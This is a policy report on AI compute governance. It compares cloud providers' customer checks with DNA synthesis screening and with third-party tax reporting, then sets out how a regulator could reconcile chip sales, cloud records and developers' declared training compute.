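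Closer monitoring might not help much either. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) concludes that misuse such as intensively using a model to search for software flaws may not take enough compute for a provider to notice an unusual pattern. It also casts doubt on whether scanning customers' activity on the necessary scale would be legally and commercially viable.

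The group is technically a developer, since it has modified a model. *Beyond Training* describes a proposal for such "downstream" developers that would start with voluntary guidance and duties on the original developer, before regulating downstream developers directly. This order makes sense because four people who intend to break the law are unlikely to comply with a reporting rule, while the original developer can test how easily someone could remove the safeguards and can decide not to publish the model.

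### When the provider check works

The provider check works best when a customer rents a lot of chips, as the startup does. In the example, Meta has even more chips but owns them, so the provider check is weak unless it covers internal use and an outsider can verify the records. The small group may rent its chips, but it needs so few that the check is nearly irrelevant.

The shell company falls in between. Its order is large enough for an operator to examine individually, but an honest company could place the same order, so the check is useful only if the operator traces the shell company's owner.

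The provider check is therefore strongest in what may be the rarest of these cases. Few unknown startups can raise $183 million for a training run, whereas small groups adapt open-weight models all the time. But without the provider check, a regulator would have hardly any way to learn about the startup in time, while it has other ways to learn about Meta. If the main fear is a powerful model from an unexpected source, the startup case still matters even if it is rare.

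It may also become less rare. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, after three years an equally capable model would take 4,000 H100s and $23 million at the same rental price. More startups could afford that, and more providers could host it.

### Where the chips, provider and customer are

The shell company's order involves at least four countries. The chips and their operator are in Japan, the customer is in Singapore, its parent company is in China, and the chips' designer is in the US. Japan has the most direct power because it can inspect the data center. The US can threaten the operator's future chip supply. Singapore can demand the customer's ownership records, and China has little reason to help.

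Lehdonvirta and colleagues point out that countries have different means of influence. The US has jurisdiction over many leading developers, while the EU controls access to a large market. Malaysia has neither advantage to the same degree, but it can require the data centers in Johor to identify their customers. A country with no significant data centers can't use the provider check.

An October 2023 census found 101 cloud regions (groups of nearby data centers) with GPUs, including 27 in China and 22 in the US. Only the US and the Netherlands had regions that offered H100s, the most powerful chips in the census.

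The US, the EU, the UK, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia together had 51 of the 71 GPU regions outside mainland China and Hong Kong, so a fairly small group of governments could have covered most of them. Their share of the computing power was probably higher, since the experts interviewed generally expected US regions to have more chips. But the census left out neoclouds, private clusters and Google's own AI chips, so it's only a rough guide to who would need to agree.

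The location of advanced chips can also change quickly. Malaysia had one GPU region in the census, and its best chips dated from 2017. Yet Megaspeed's Malaysian unit later ordered 2,362 H100 servers, or nearly 19,000 chips, according to records Reuters reviewed. Even if only part of that order arrived, a country that hardly mattered for AI in 2023 could host a large training run within a few years.

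A customer can move its code and data to another country over the internet, but it needs enough chips there. Sixteen chips are available almost anywhere. A thousand are harder to find, though *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that a customer refused by one provider can spread its work over several providers or countries. Few places outside the main AI countries are likely to have 32,000 connected H100s to spare. One expert in the census study said that even the hyperscalers cannot handle everything customers bring them, and some of their regions have very few GPUs.

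Of the four checks, the provider check would therefore be the hardest for the startup to escape by going abroad, at least in the short term. Over several years, providers could build data centers wherever the rules were loosest, and customers would follow. For this reason, Heim and colleagues consider it essential that many countries adopt provider checks. Until they do, the US can slow the move abroad by requiring licenses for chips that go to countries with weak supervision, as it now does for Malaysia and four other countries. This works only while the best chips depend on US technology.

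## What DNA synthesis screening shows about checks run by suppliers

Companies that make DNA to order have checked orders and customers for about 20 years, much as Egan and Heim want cloud providers to do. A customer submits a sequence, which is the order of chemical letters in the DNA, and the company makes and ships it. Short pieces can arrive within 24 hours and gene-length pieces in about a week, according to EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025).

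Most buyers of synthetic DNA are drug companies, universities and contract laboratories, but someone could also order DNA to make a dangerous virus or toxin. Suppliers are well placed to look for such a buyer because they turn a digital design into physical material. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, call this step the key chokepoint for preventing misuse.

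### From order to shipment

The supplier's software first compares the order with a database of "sequences of concern", which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If it finds a match, a person usually reviews the order, because many matches turn out to be harmless.

The supplier also verifies the customer. A vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order a sequence that a company with no laboratory should not get. According to SynBioBeta, suppliers following the industry's main voluntary protocol may send sequences from regulated pathogens only to verified laboratories doing legitimate research, never to resellers. Cloud companies, by contrast, often sell through resellers.

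The supplier then fills the order, refuses it or reports it to the authorities, and keeps a record. New US rules require suppliers to keep records for at least eight years, compared with two years in the 2024 US proposal for cloud providers.

### The industry's own protocol

Suppliers started screening before any government asked them to. They wanted to prevent misuse and to influence the regulation they expected, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). An early group of companies agreed on a way to report suspicious orders to the FBI, but the group relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

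In July 2009, two of the largest suppliers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a cheaper standard in which software would compare orders with a prepared list and nobody would review the results. Critics said this was less effective than what many companies already did, and the two withdrew the plan by September. That November they joined three others in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow a common protocol. The five founders made 80% of all synthesized genes, according to the trade publication GEN, so their agreement covered most of the market.

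The consortium had 23 members by 2022. To join, a company had to show that it could screen orders, but the consortium did not retest members afterwards, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). A member's screening could therefore deteriorate without anyone outside the company noticing.

### Rules tied to federal funding

The US government issued voluntary screening guidance in 2010 and went further in April 2024. Under White House OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), researchers with federal life sciences funding were to buy only from suppliers that screened. These rules were due to start in April 2025 and become stricter in October 2026.

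President Trump revoked the order behind the framework in January 2025. In May 2025 he ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days and to extend screening to research without federal funding. The May order also called for legislative proposals within 180 days, a step that Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed in *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025).

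The replacement arrived on November 5, 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls it a real improvement. (NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is a nonprofit that also works on biological threats.) Under the new policy, recipients of federal life sciences funding may buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from approved suppliers. These suppliers must verify customers and send every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the letters of DNA and RNA) to a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding and become ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

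The policy takes full effect only in October 2027. In early December 2026, the rules stood as follows:

| Place | Rule | Status | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | National policy of November 2026 | Taking effect in stages | Federally funded buyers, and suppliers that want to sell to them |
| US | Senate bill S. 3741 | Not law | Private companies too |
| UK | Screening guidance of 2024 | Voluntary | Nobody |
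| EU | Proposed Biotech Act | Adoption expected in 2027 | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Stalled | Private suppliers |

No US law yet requires every DNA supplier to screen its orders. Some narrower laws apply regardless of funding, including export controls and rules on possessing the complete genomes of certain viruses. The House has its own screening bill, H.R. 10197, and legislators in California and New York have introduced others.

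The EU proposal is stricter than the current US policy. Member states would audit suppliers, and fines could reach 5% of annual worldwide revenue, according to Mehta and Hopkins. In August 2026 Britain was planning tighter control of AI in gene-making technology, according to Berita Harian's *Britain perketat kawalan AI elak senjata biologi* (2026).

### How many suppliers screen

*Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide, or under 10%, have screening that an outsider can identify. This figure probably understates how much screening happens. Some suppliers may screen without advertising it, and the largest ones, which handle far more orders than the average supplier, commonly screen. Large Chinese suppliers such as BGI have joined the consortium even though China has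 no national screening rule.

Small suppliers screen less consistently, often because nobody has told them what to do. Researchers interviewed in 15 African countries reported that the companies they used did little or no screening. The funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, according to *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026). To reach that goal, hundreds of small companies would have to start screening or show that they already do.

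### False alarms and cost

Dangerous organisms share many genes with harmless ones, so a match is only weak evidence of danger. Participants at a 2008 industry workshop complained about the high rate of false alarms. The 2024 US framework let suppliers exempt sequences that matched a regulated organism but posed no known risk, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

The accuracy of screening is hard to measure because experts disagree about which sequences are dangerous. Without a common set of test sequences, two suppliers could report very different error rates just because they used different definitions. *Progress And Prospects For a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* describes how a consortium working group began building one.

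The average cost of screening an order depends mainly on how often a person has to review one. Suppose a half-hour review costs $30. If the software flags 2% of orders, reviews add an average of 60 cents per order. If it flags 20%, they add $6. These figures are invented, but they show why false alarms matter so much to a business with many small orders. Epstein and colleagues report that human review became a burden as falling DNA prices left suppliers with little margin to pay for it.

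Zakaria and colleagues cite studies of the UK and the EU in which the benefits of screening exceeded the costs. But the supplier pays for screening while everyone benefits, so a supplier can lose money on a check that is well worth it for society.

### Tests and repairs

Tests over the years, including a 2025 study in *Science* on AI-designed proteins, have found that screening could miss hazardous orders. Major suppliers updated their screening methods in response, but later tests found the updated tools varied in quality.

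Under the November 2026 policy, NIST will set standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and routinely test both screeners and suppliers. The old system relied mostly on suppliers' own statements. NIST may not be able to do all this, because the policy makes its duties subject to available funding. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that the money would arrive, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*.

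A regulator could test cloud providers in a similar way. It could set up a fictitious Singapore company with a parent in Shenzhen, ask for 1,000 H100s, and see whether the provider discovered the parent. The test would be cheap because the provider wouldn't have to supply any chips, and it would reveal more about the provider's checks than its written compliance program does. The regulator might want to withhold the names of providers that failed until they had fixed the problem. Monrad and colleagues want DNA policy to keep bad actors similarly uncertain about which suppliers are weak.

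### Careful suppliers and their competitors

A DNA supplier that doesn't screen can offer lower prices, faster delivery and less paperwork. Zakaria and colleagues call this a free-rider problem, because suppliers that screen pay for protection that their competitors undermine. The White House acknowledges the problem in the preamble to its policy, according to NTI. But the policy solves only part of it, because a supplier that sells only to private customers still has little reason to pay for screening.

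This helps explain why major US suppliers have endorsed a law covering the whole US market. Large companies may also like such a law because they can afford to comply more easily than small ones. Mehta and Hopkins suggest reducing this advantage by encouraging independent screening services, so that small suppliers don't have to build their own systems.

The same competition could affect cloud providers. A provider that spends two weeks tracing a customer's owners may lose the order to one that only asks for a credit card. Customer verification would therefore work better as a duty on all providers of large clusters than as a voluntary standard. A shared verification service could help smaller GPU clouds, which are unlikely to have staff to investigate shell companies.

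Copying the funding condition would achieve much less for compute than for DNA synthesis. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that 25% of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding, which implies that about 75% does. Frontier AI developers mostly spend private money, so a condition on research grants would affect few of them.

But governments have other ways to influence suppliers abroad. The US buys around 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA. Mehta and Hopkins think rules for that market could affect about half of global orders, because foreign suppliers want US customers. Foreign cloud companies similarly want US chips, and the November 2026 rule on remote access already uses this dependence.

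### Split orders

A buyer can divide a suspicious DNA order among several suppliers, just as an AI developer can divide its compute among several clouds. In 2004, the Harvard biologist George Church proposed addressing this with a clearinghouse that would investigate suspicious matches and look for related orders at other suppliers. More than 20 years later, methods for examining orders together are still at an early stage, according to Zakaria and colleagues, and suppliers share information only voluntarily and unevenly.

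Under the new US policy, screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities. This could help the authorities connect several suspicious orders from one buyer, but it won't help if each part of a split order looks innocent and no supplier flags it.

A cloud regulator would have the same problem if providers reported only suspicious customers, so it would need the name and total compute of every large customer. That is a lot of commercial information, though far less than a record of every DNA order, because few cloud customers rent hundreds of advanced chips.

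Shared records are probably more urgent for DNA than for cloud computing, because splitting an order between suppliers is less of a burden for a DNA buyer than for an AI developer.

### Benchtop synthesizers and privately owned chips

A laboratory can buy a benchtop synthesizer and make DNA on site instead of ordering it. No supplier then sees each sequence, much as no cloud provider sees what Meta does in its own data center.

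The November 2026 policy builds the check into the machine. A new synthesizer sold to a federally funded laboratory must block any job that a verified screener has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. The Chip Security Act would not require the AI equivalent, which would be a chip that cannot start a training run until an outside body approves it.

Machines already in use are exempt, a weakness that chip tracking shares. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins worries that people could misuse these machines, and the policy only encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy them back, according to 王.

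### Where the comparison fails

A DNA supplier has to read an order to fill it, whereas a cloud provider normally can't read the program that runs on its chips. DNA customers have trade secrets too, and early screening software compared orders with a local database to avoid sending them to an outside one, but the supplier itself always knows the sequence.

Reading a customer's code might not help a cloud provider much. A DNA sequence can match a known pathogen, but there is no list of dangerous training runs to compare the code with. The code for a dangerous model may look much like the code for a harmless one, and even the developer may not know what the model can do before testing it.

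Checking the customer therefore matters much more for cloud providers than for DNA suppliers. The first stage of the 2024 DNA framework required suppliers to verify a customer's legitimacy only if screening flagged the sequence. A cloud provider has to decide which customers to investigate based on the size of the order and what it knows about the buyer.

Cloud providers can afford more thorough checks on large orders than DNA suppliers can on most of theirs. A $10,000 investigation would be far too expensive for most DNA orders, but it would add only about 0.2% to the $5.7 million rent for 1,000 H100s over 90 days. A cloud provider can therefore have a person examine every order of that size, without relying on software to choose which ones to review.

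A cloud provider also has more time to find problems than a DNA supplier does, because it can stop a training run partway through. A DNA supplier can't take back an order once it has shipped, so it has only a few days to check it beforehand.

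## What tax compliance shows about reports from third parties

DNA suppliers check orders so that they can refuse dangerous ones, while tax agencies require companies to report on other people. Under this third-party reporting, an employer tells the government what it paid each worker, and a bank reports the interest it paid each customer. Under self-reporting, the government has only the taxpayer's own figures, just as a regulator may have only a developer's word about a safety test.

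A cloud provider's record of how much computing a developer used would be a third-party report. Economists have studied how well such reports work in taxation for decades, but no comparable evidence exists yet for AI.

### Why few people lie about their wages

Suppose a worker hides $10,000 of income from a 30% tax. The lie saves $3,000. If the tax agency finds out, the worker has to pay the $3,000 plus a fine of half that amount, or $4,500 in all. In the simplest model of deterrence, the worker lies if

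tax saved > probability of detection × cost of being caught.

If the agency relies on random audits of 1% of taxpayers, the expected cost of lying is only $45. To make lying unprofitable, it would have to audit more than two-thirds of taxpayers or raise the cost of being caught above $300,000.

Now suppose the employer also reports the worker's pay. A computer compares the two figures, and the agency follows up on 95% of the mismatches. The expected cost of lying rises to $4,275, which is more than the worker would save, even though the agency does no more random audits.

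The standard economic model of tax evasion, from 1972, predicts that the low audit rates and fines in rich countries would lead to far more cheating than actually occurs. Reports from third parties help to explain the difference, and Kleven, Kreiner and Saez (2015) argue in *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?* that they account for most of it. The average audit rate matters little to a worker whose employer has already reported the worker's pay correctly to the government. Some other researchers have attributed the difference to guilt or social norms.

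The employer must also have no reason to help workers understate their wages. Employers usually deduct wages from their taxable profit, so an employer that understated wages would have to report a higher profit and pay more tax, provided the government could see its sales and purchases.

### Misreporting in the United States

The latest figures from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, fit this reasoning well. The table comes from the IRS's *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024).

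| Who else reports the income | Examples | Share misreported | Projected tax lost, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employer, which also withholds tax | Wages | 1% | $9 billion |
| The payer, usually without withholding | Interest, dividends, pensions | 6% | $22 billion |
| Almost nobody | Sole proprietors' profits, rents, farm income | 55% | $179 billion |

Partnership income and capital gains, which other parties report only in part, account for another $71 billion.

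The percentages are less precise than they look. They come from audits for the tax years 2014 to 2016, and the dollar figures are based on the assumption that people have behaved the same way since. The IRS also adds a statistical estimate of the income that auditors missed, according to its *Tax Gap Projections Methodology* (2024). An update was due in the fall of 2025, according to Johnson's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, but the 2022 figures were still the latest in November 2026.

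For a sole proprietor, the 55% refers to profit, so it doesn't mean that small businesses hide more than half their sales. Someone with $100,000 in sales and $60,000 in costs has a profit of $40,000, and could hide 55% of it by leaving out $22,000 of sales or inventing $22,000 of costs.

A bigger problem is that self-employed people differ from employees in other ways. They may handle more cash, keep worse records or be less bothered by cheating. The IRS comparison alone can't separate these causes from the effect of third-party reports.

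### The Danish audit experiment

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) provides better evidence, from a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers in Denmark. The tax agency thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the other half. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

The audits found that people had evaded tax on about 0.3% of the income that third parties reported and roughly 40% of self-reported income. Third parties report most Danish income, so evasion was low overall.

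Earlier audits and letters threatening an audit made people declare more self-reported income. They had no effect on income that third parties reported, presumably because people were already declaring nearly all of it. Similarly, in an experiment in Chile that Kleven, Kreiner and Saez cite, the threat of an audit had much less effect on sales that both the buyer and the seller had to report.

The Danish agency randomized the audits and letters, but not the third-party reporting. The study is therefore very good evidence that extra audits achieve little where a third-party report already exists. It is somewhat weaker evidence that the reports make taxpayers honest, although it is hard to think of another explanation for so large a difference.

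### What happened when governments added new reports

In 2011 the US began requiring payment companies to report businesses' card sales to the IRS. *Does credit-card information reporting improve small-business tax compliance?* (Slemrod, Collins and colleagues, 2017) examined the tax returns of all US sole proprietors from 2004 to 2012. The overall effect on compliance was fairly small. Only about 1 million of 23 million sole proprietors received such a report in the first year, and those who did could still hide their cash sales.

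The effect was much larger among businesses whose declared sales equalled or slightly exceeded their reported card sales. Up to 30% of this group filed a business tax return for the first time because of the new reports. Those that had filed before declared up to 24% more sales, but also as much as 13% more expenses, which no third party reported. Much of the added expenses went under "Other Expenses". The researchers had no audit data, so they couldn't tell how many of these expenses were false. Some may have been real expenses that businesses had left out while hiding the matching sales.

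Ecuador's experience was more discouraging. In 2011 and 2012 its tax agency sent almost 8,000 notices to firms that had declared less revenue than their customers, banks and other sources had reported. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) found that only 10% to 20% of the firms filed a corrected return. Some firms never received their notice, but most ignored it, and legal obstacles made it hard for the agency to prosecute.

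When the notice gave the amount of the gap between a firm's declared revenue and third-party reports, firms that responded raised their declared revenue by 93 cents for each dollar of the gap. They also raised their declared costs by 96 cents for each dollar of added revenue. A sample notice lists declared revenue of $190,500 and third-party reports of $255,300, a gap of $64,800. A typical responding firm would have added about $60,300 in revenue and $57,900 in costs, leaving only about $2,400 in extra profit to tax.

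Honest mistakes probably don't explain this. More than a quarter of the notified firms had originally declared no revenue, and the new costs appeared most often under "Other Administrative Costs", which an auditor would find hard to check.

The two studies suggest that a third-party report makes people tell the truth about the number in the report but does little to make them truthful about anything else. The government also has to act when what people declare doesn't match the report. In Ecuador it often did not, so punishment remained unlikely even when detection was likely.

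### How many people know the truth

Kleven, Kreiner and Saez start from the possibility that an employer and its workers agree to report lower wages and share the tax they save. If the employer and workers could all be sure that nobody would ever reveal the agreement, they would report no wages at all, and third-party reporting would be useless.

In practice, someone may talk. An employee may fall out with the boss, have a crisis of conscience, or show a tax inspector the wrong set of books. If each of N people who know the truth has a probability ε of revealing it, and they act independently, the chance that at least one does so is

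1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ.

With ε at 1%, the chance is 5% if five people know and 67% if 110 people know. In the earlier example, a 50% fine deters lying once the probability of detection passes two-thirds. A company where at least 110 people know the true wages would therefore do better to report honestly, even without random audits.

Danish data fit the model. In audits of randomly chosen firms, those with more employees evaded less tax. But large firms also have professional accountants and reputations to protect, so the data don't prove that fear of exposure is the cause.

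A lie is harder to keep secret when more people know about it, but even a large company can limit that knowledge to a few people. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez point out that big companies rarely falsify ordinary wages but do sometimes use illegal tax shelters, which only a few accountants understand.

A cloud provider would need many people's cooperation to hide a large computing order. An order for 32,000 chips involves salespeople, engineers and the finance department, and the contract may also go to auditors and lenders. The provider would also have to falsify the accounts it uses to run its business. Megaspeed's records of its deals with an Alibaba subsidiary eventually reached Reuters, though too late to prevent the deals.

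Five people might be enough to lie about who owns the customer or whether the chips were training a model. A regulator should therefore ask for figures taken straight from the billing system, which many employees use, and put less trust in a statement prepared by one compliance officer.

The 1% is only an illustration. AI companies may be better than most at keeping secrets, because many of their employees own shares that would lose value if the company got into trouble. The US offers tax whistleblowers 15% to 30% of the money it recovers in large cases. An AI regulator could pay similar rewards, but it would have to fund them another way, such as through fines, because an unreported training run leaves no unpaid tax to collect.

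### Which lessons apply to cloud providers

The tax studies did not involve AI, so applying them to cloud providers is an inference. The inference is most convincing for developers that a regulator doesn't know about. Card reports led some businesses to file for the first time, and the IRS uses reports from employers and others to estimate the income of people who don't file a return. A cloud provider's report could similarly reveal a startup that had ordered 32,000 chips without telling anyone.

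The inference is also fairly strong for the amount of computing, which resembles a wage because both sides need the same number to settle the bill. If a developer declared 8 × 10²⁵ operations and its provider's records suggested 2 × 10²⁶, the regulator would have good reason to ask questions.

Safety tests are more like a small business's costs, since no outsider routinely records them. The Danish results suggest that a regulator with a limited number of inspectors should have them check the tests and rely on the providers' reports for computing totals.

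There are also far fewer AI developers than taxpayers. A tax agency needs automatic matching because it can't audit everyone, but a regulator could audit every known frontier developer each year. For those developers, provider reports would mainly be useful between audits.

Detection doesn't help if the fine is too small. Suppose a developer understates its computing to avoid a safety rule, which lets it release a model two weeks early and gain $20 million. California's maximum fine of $1 million would not outweigh that gain even if the state were certain to catch the developer. The EU's maximum of $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue would be enough if the chance of detection were above about 3%. These figures leave out damage to the company's reputation, which might cost it more than the Californian fine.

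A tax agency can also collect unpaid tax with interest years later, but a regulator can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The regulator therefore needs something more like withholding tax from wages, such as Heim and colleagues' proposal to withhold compute until a developer has notified the government. Withholding may partly explain why misreporting is 1% for wages and 6% for pensions and interest, but these kinds of income differ in other ways too.

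### Providers with a stake in the developer

When a company such as Google is both cloud provider and developer, the regulator has no second figure to compare with the company's own, so a false figure would not trigger an automatic check. The company's internal records may still be fairly reliable, because many employees use them and any of those employees could expose a false report.

The provider may also own part of its customer:

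- After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of the company, and OpenAI committed to buying $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.
- In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft.
- In February 2026 Amazon, which had already invested $8 billion in Anthropic, agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, which expanded its contract for Amazon's cloud.

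Suppose an accurate report from Microsoft would delay an OpenAI model and reduce OpenAI's value by $1 billion. Microsoft's 27% share of the loss would be $270 million, on top of any cloud revenue it lost. If the regulator had a 10% chance of detecting a false report, the fine would have to exceed $2.7 billion to deter Microsoft on financial grounds alone.

A provider that owns no shares in a customer may still depend on it for revenue. Microsoft accounted for 62% of the 2024 revenue of CoreWeave, a large neocloud. A provider in that position would hesitate to send the government a report that might drive the customer away. Even a provider with many customers loses some rental income if a regulator stops a training run, and unlike an employer, it has no tax deduction that gives it a reason to report.

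None of this is evidence that Microsoft, Amazon or CoreWeave would falsify a report. Listed companies have a lot to lose from fraud, and their investors expect them to record all their revenue. A provider that has invested in a developer may also want to know early if the developer is taking risks that could lead to a scandal. But we can't infer from the tax studies how honest such providers would be, because employers don't usually own a share of their workers' future earnings. The nearest comparison may be a small family business, where the people who would have to report on each other share the gains from cheating, and where tax enforcement is weak even in rich countries.

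A regulator could reduce the conflict of interest by requiring providers to disclose their stakes in customers and by having an outside auditor compare the usage reports with revenue. It could also penalize the provider for a false report separately from the developer, because otherwise the provider would share the gains while only the developer risked punishment.

### Moving to what nobody reports

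If providers reported only computing totals, developers might do what Ecuador's firms did and change a different number. Suppose a provider reports that a customer performed 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, and the law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶. The developer could confirm the total but claim that only a third of it went into training the model and the rest into experiments and serving users. The declared training compute would then be 5 × 10²⁵, half the threshold. The provider can't see enough to tell whether the claim is true.

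One answer from tax systems is to tax companies' sales as a backstop to taxing their profits. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez cite research on this from Pakistan. A tax on sales distorts production, but sales are easier to observe than profits, and companies can't reduce the tax by inventing costs. The equivalent for AI would be a duty based on all the computing a customer uses, whatever the customer says it is for. The US rule of November 2026 mostly works this way. But such a duty would also apply to companies that only run finished models, so it would have to be light enough for them to bear.

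A developer could also avoid reporting altogether, for example by buying its own chips or renting in a country without reporting rules. Similarly, a business can offer a discount for cash to avoid card reports. Slemrod and colleagues couldn't detect that response in their data, so the tax evidence is little help in predicting how common it would be.

Regulators would also have to decide whether to show developers the provider's figure. In Ecuador, firms that knew the size of the gap between their declared revenue and third-party reports raised their declared revenue by 93 cents per dollar of the gap, compared with 36 cents for firms that did not. But over a third of the firms that amended their returns declared exactly the third-party figure, although it was only a lower bound on their true revenue. An AI developer that saw its provider's figure might likewise declare only that amount and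 leave out computing done on its own chips. It would probably be better to ask the developer for its total first and then compare the two.

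## Cross-checking chip sales, cloud records and developer reports

An AI regulator could compare the chips that companies sold, the computing that cloud providers supplied, and the training that developers declared, much as a tax agency compares an employer's report with a worker's return. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls the core of this method compute accounting. The regulator subtracts the computing whose use it has verified from the total the chips could have done, then checks whether the remainder is enough for a large training run.

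### From chips sold to training runs

Suppose buyers in one country have acquired 100,000 H100s. The regulator would go through six steps:

1. Count the chips sold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes collecting the previous few years' sales records from chip designers, server makers and distributors.
2. Place the chips in data centers, using serial numbers that the owners declare. In the example, the regulator finds 94,000.
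3. Assign the chips to users. Cloud providers report that customers rent 80,000, and owners report that they use 10,000 themselves. Nobody has explained the other 4,000.
4. Convert the chips' capacity to FLOP.
5. Compare the result with the training runs that developers have declared.
6. Investigate whatever is left over.

Over 90 days at 40% utilization, the unexplained chips could perform

4,000 chips × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 7.8 million seconds × 0.4 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

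A gap of 4% can therefore hide a training run above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

| | Chips | Possible operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Rented to cloud customers | 80,000 | 2.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Used by their owners | 10,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Located but unexplained | 4,000 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Not located | 6,000 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |

The regulator should reconcile the records in chips and hours before converting anything to FLOP. If utilization could be anywhere from 30% to 50%, the estimate for the 80,000 rented chips is uncertain by about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, ten times what the unexplained chips could perform, so converting first would hide the discrepancy.

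Comparing the total with declared training runs is difficult because final training runs take only part of a developer's computing. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI divided its computing roughly evenly in 2025 between serving users and research and development, and most of the research share in 2024 went to experiments. If developers declared only their final runs, even honest ones would leave much of their computing unexplained, so they would need to declare all their large uses. The figures would still differ because chips often repeat operations to save memory. For example, a developer might declare 10²⁵ operations for a run in which the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵.

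The gap of 4,000 chips may have an innocent explanation. Some chips may be broken or not yet rented out. If providers report only large customers, 500 small ones with eight chips each would also account for all 4,000. Providers could fix this by reporting one total for all their small customers. To check whether the remaining chips are in use, the regulator could start with the electricity bill, since 4,000 busy H100s draw about 4 megawatts and idle ones draw much less.

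The 6,000 chips that nobody has located may be new. If a country's stock of chips doubles every year, the last month's sales make up 5.6% of it, so a one-month delay between sale and installation would explain nearly all of them. The regulator could check whether the same serial numbers turn up in the next quarter. A chip missing for a month is probably in a warehouse or a half-finished data center, but after a year, smuggling becomes a more likely explanation.

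Even if chip sales, cloud records and developer reports all matched, a customer could still be breaking the rules. It could declare that its chips were serving a finished model while using them to train a new one.

### Which records governments receive

Companies already keep most of these figures for their own purposes, but governments receive only some of them.

| Step | What governments receive now | What new duties would need to add |
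|---|---|---|
| Chips sold | Export license applications, and some exporter reports under the November 2026 rule | Sales within the US, and later resales |
| Location | Destinations on export licenses | A registry of where chips are now |
| Users | License applications that involve large customers from China and other covered countries | Totals for every large customer and for owners' own use |
| Operations | No regular figures | Hours of use, and one formula for the conversion |
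| Declared training | Notifications to the European Commission above 10²⁵ operations, and US state reports on released models above 10²⁶ | Notice to whichever agency holds the chip records |

The Chip Security Act would allow a registry, but only for exported chips. The November rule makes data centers investigate their customers, which is different from regularly reporting each customer's usage to the government.

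The existing records are also held in different places. The Bureau of Industry and Security in Washington receives the export records, while the European Commission in Brussels receives the most systematic notifications of large training runs. Some developers voluntarily submit models to the US government before release, but these submissions don't provide a list of training runs. No agency currently appears able to carry out all six steps.

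The most valuable new duty would be for providers to report regularly on their internal use as well as their customers' use. Five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so their reports would cover most of it. The remaining 29% would take more work to cover, because it belongs to neoclouds, research laboratories, government-backed projects and companies that buy chips for themselves.

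### What happens with public data

Epoch AI has tried the first three steps for the whole world, without the power to demand records. Nvidia does not consistently break down its sales by chip, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales infers the numbers from revenue. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that sellers usually record that revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a company that only assembles servers.

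Chip locations are less certain. According to *Methodology* for data centers, Epoch AI's database covered about 46% of the world's AI compute on December 3, 2026, but the true share could be from 30% to 79%. The database's estimates of a site's power capacity are within a factor of 1.4 of the actual figure about 80% of the time. For a site with an estimated 10,000 H100s, an error of that size could mean 4,000 more chips than estimated, which is the number unexplained in the example.

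Estimates of who uses the chips are even rougher. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind's share at the end of 2025 was equivalent to between 1.0 and 2.5 million H100s. The range is wide because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products.

Double counting is another danger. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that Epoch had not subtracted Oracle's chips from those of "other" owners, which inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%. A regulator using the uncorrected figures might have searched for chips that did not exist.

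Counting chips twice can also hide a real gap. If Microsoft and a smaller cloud that it rents from both reported the same 4,000 chips, the totals in the example would match despite the unexplained chips.

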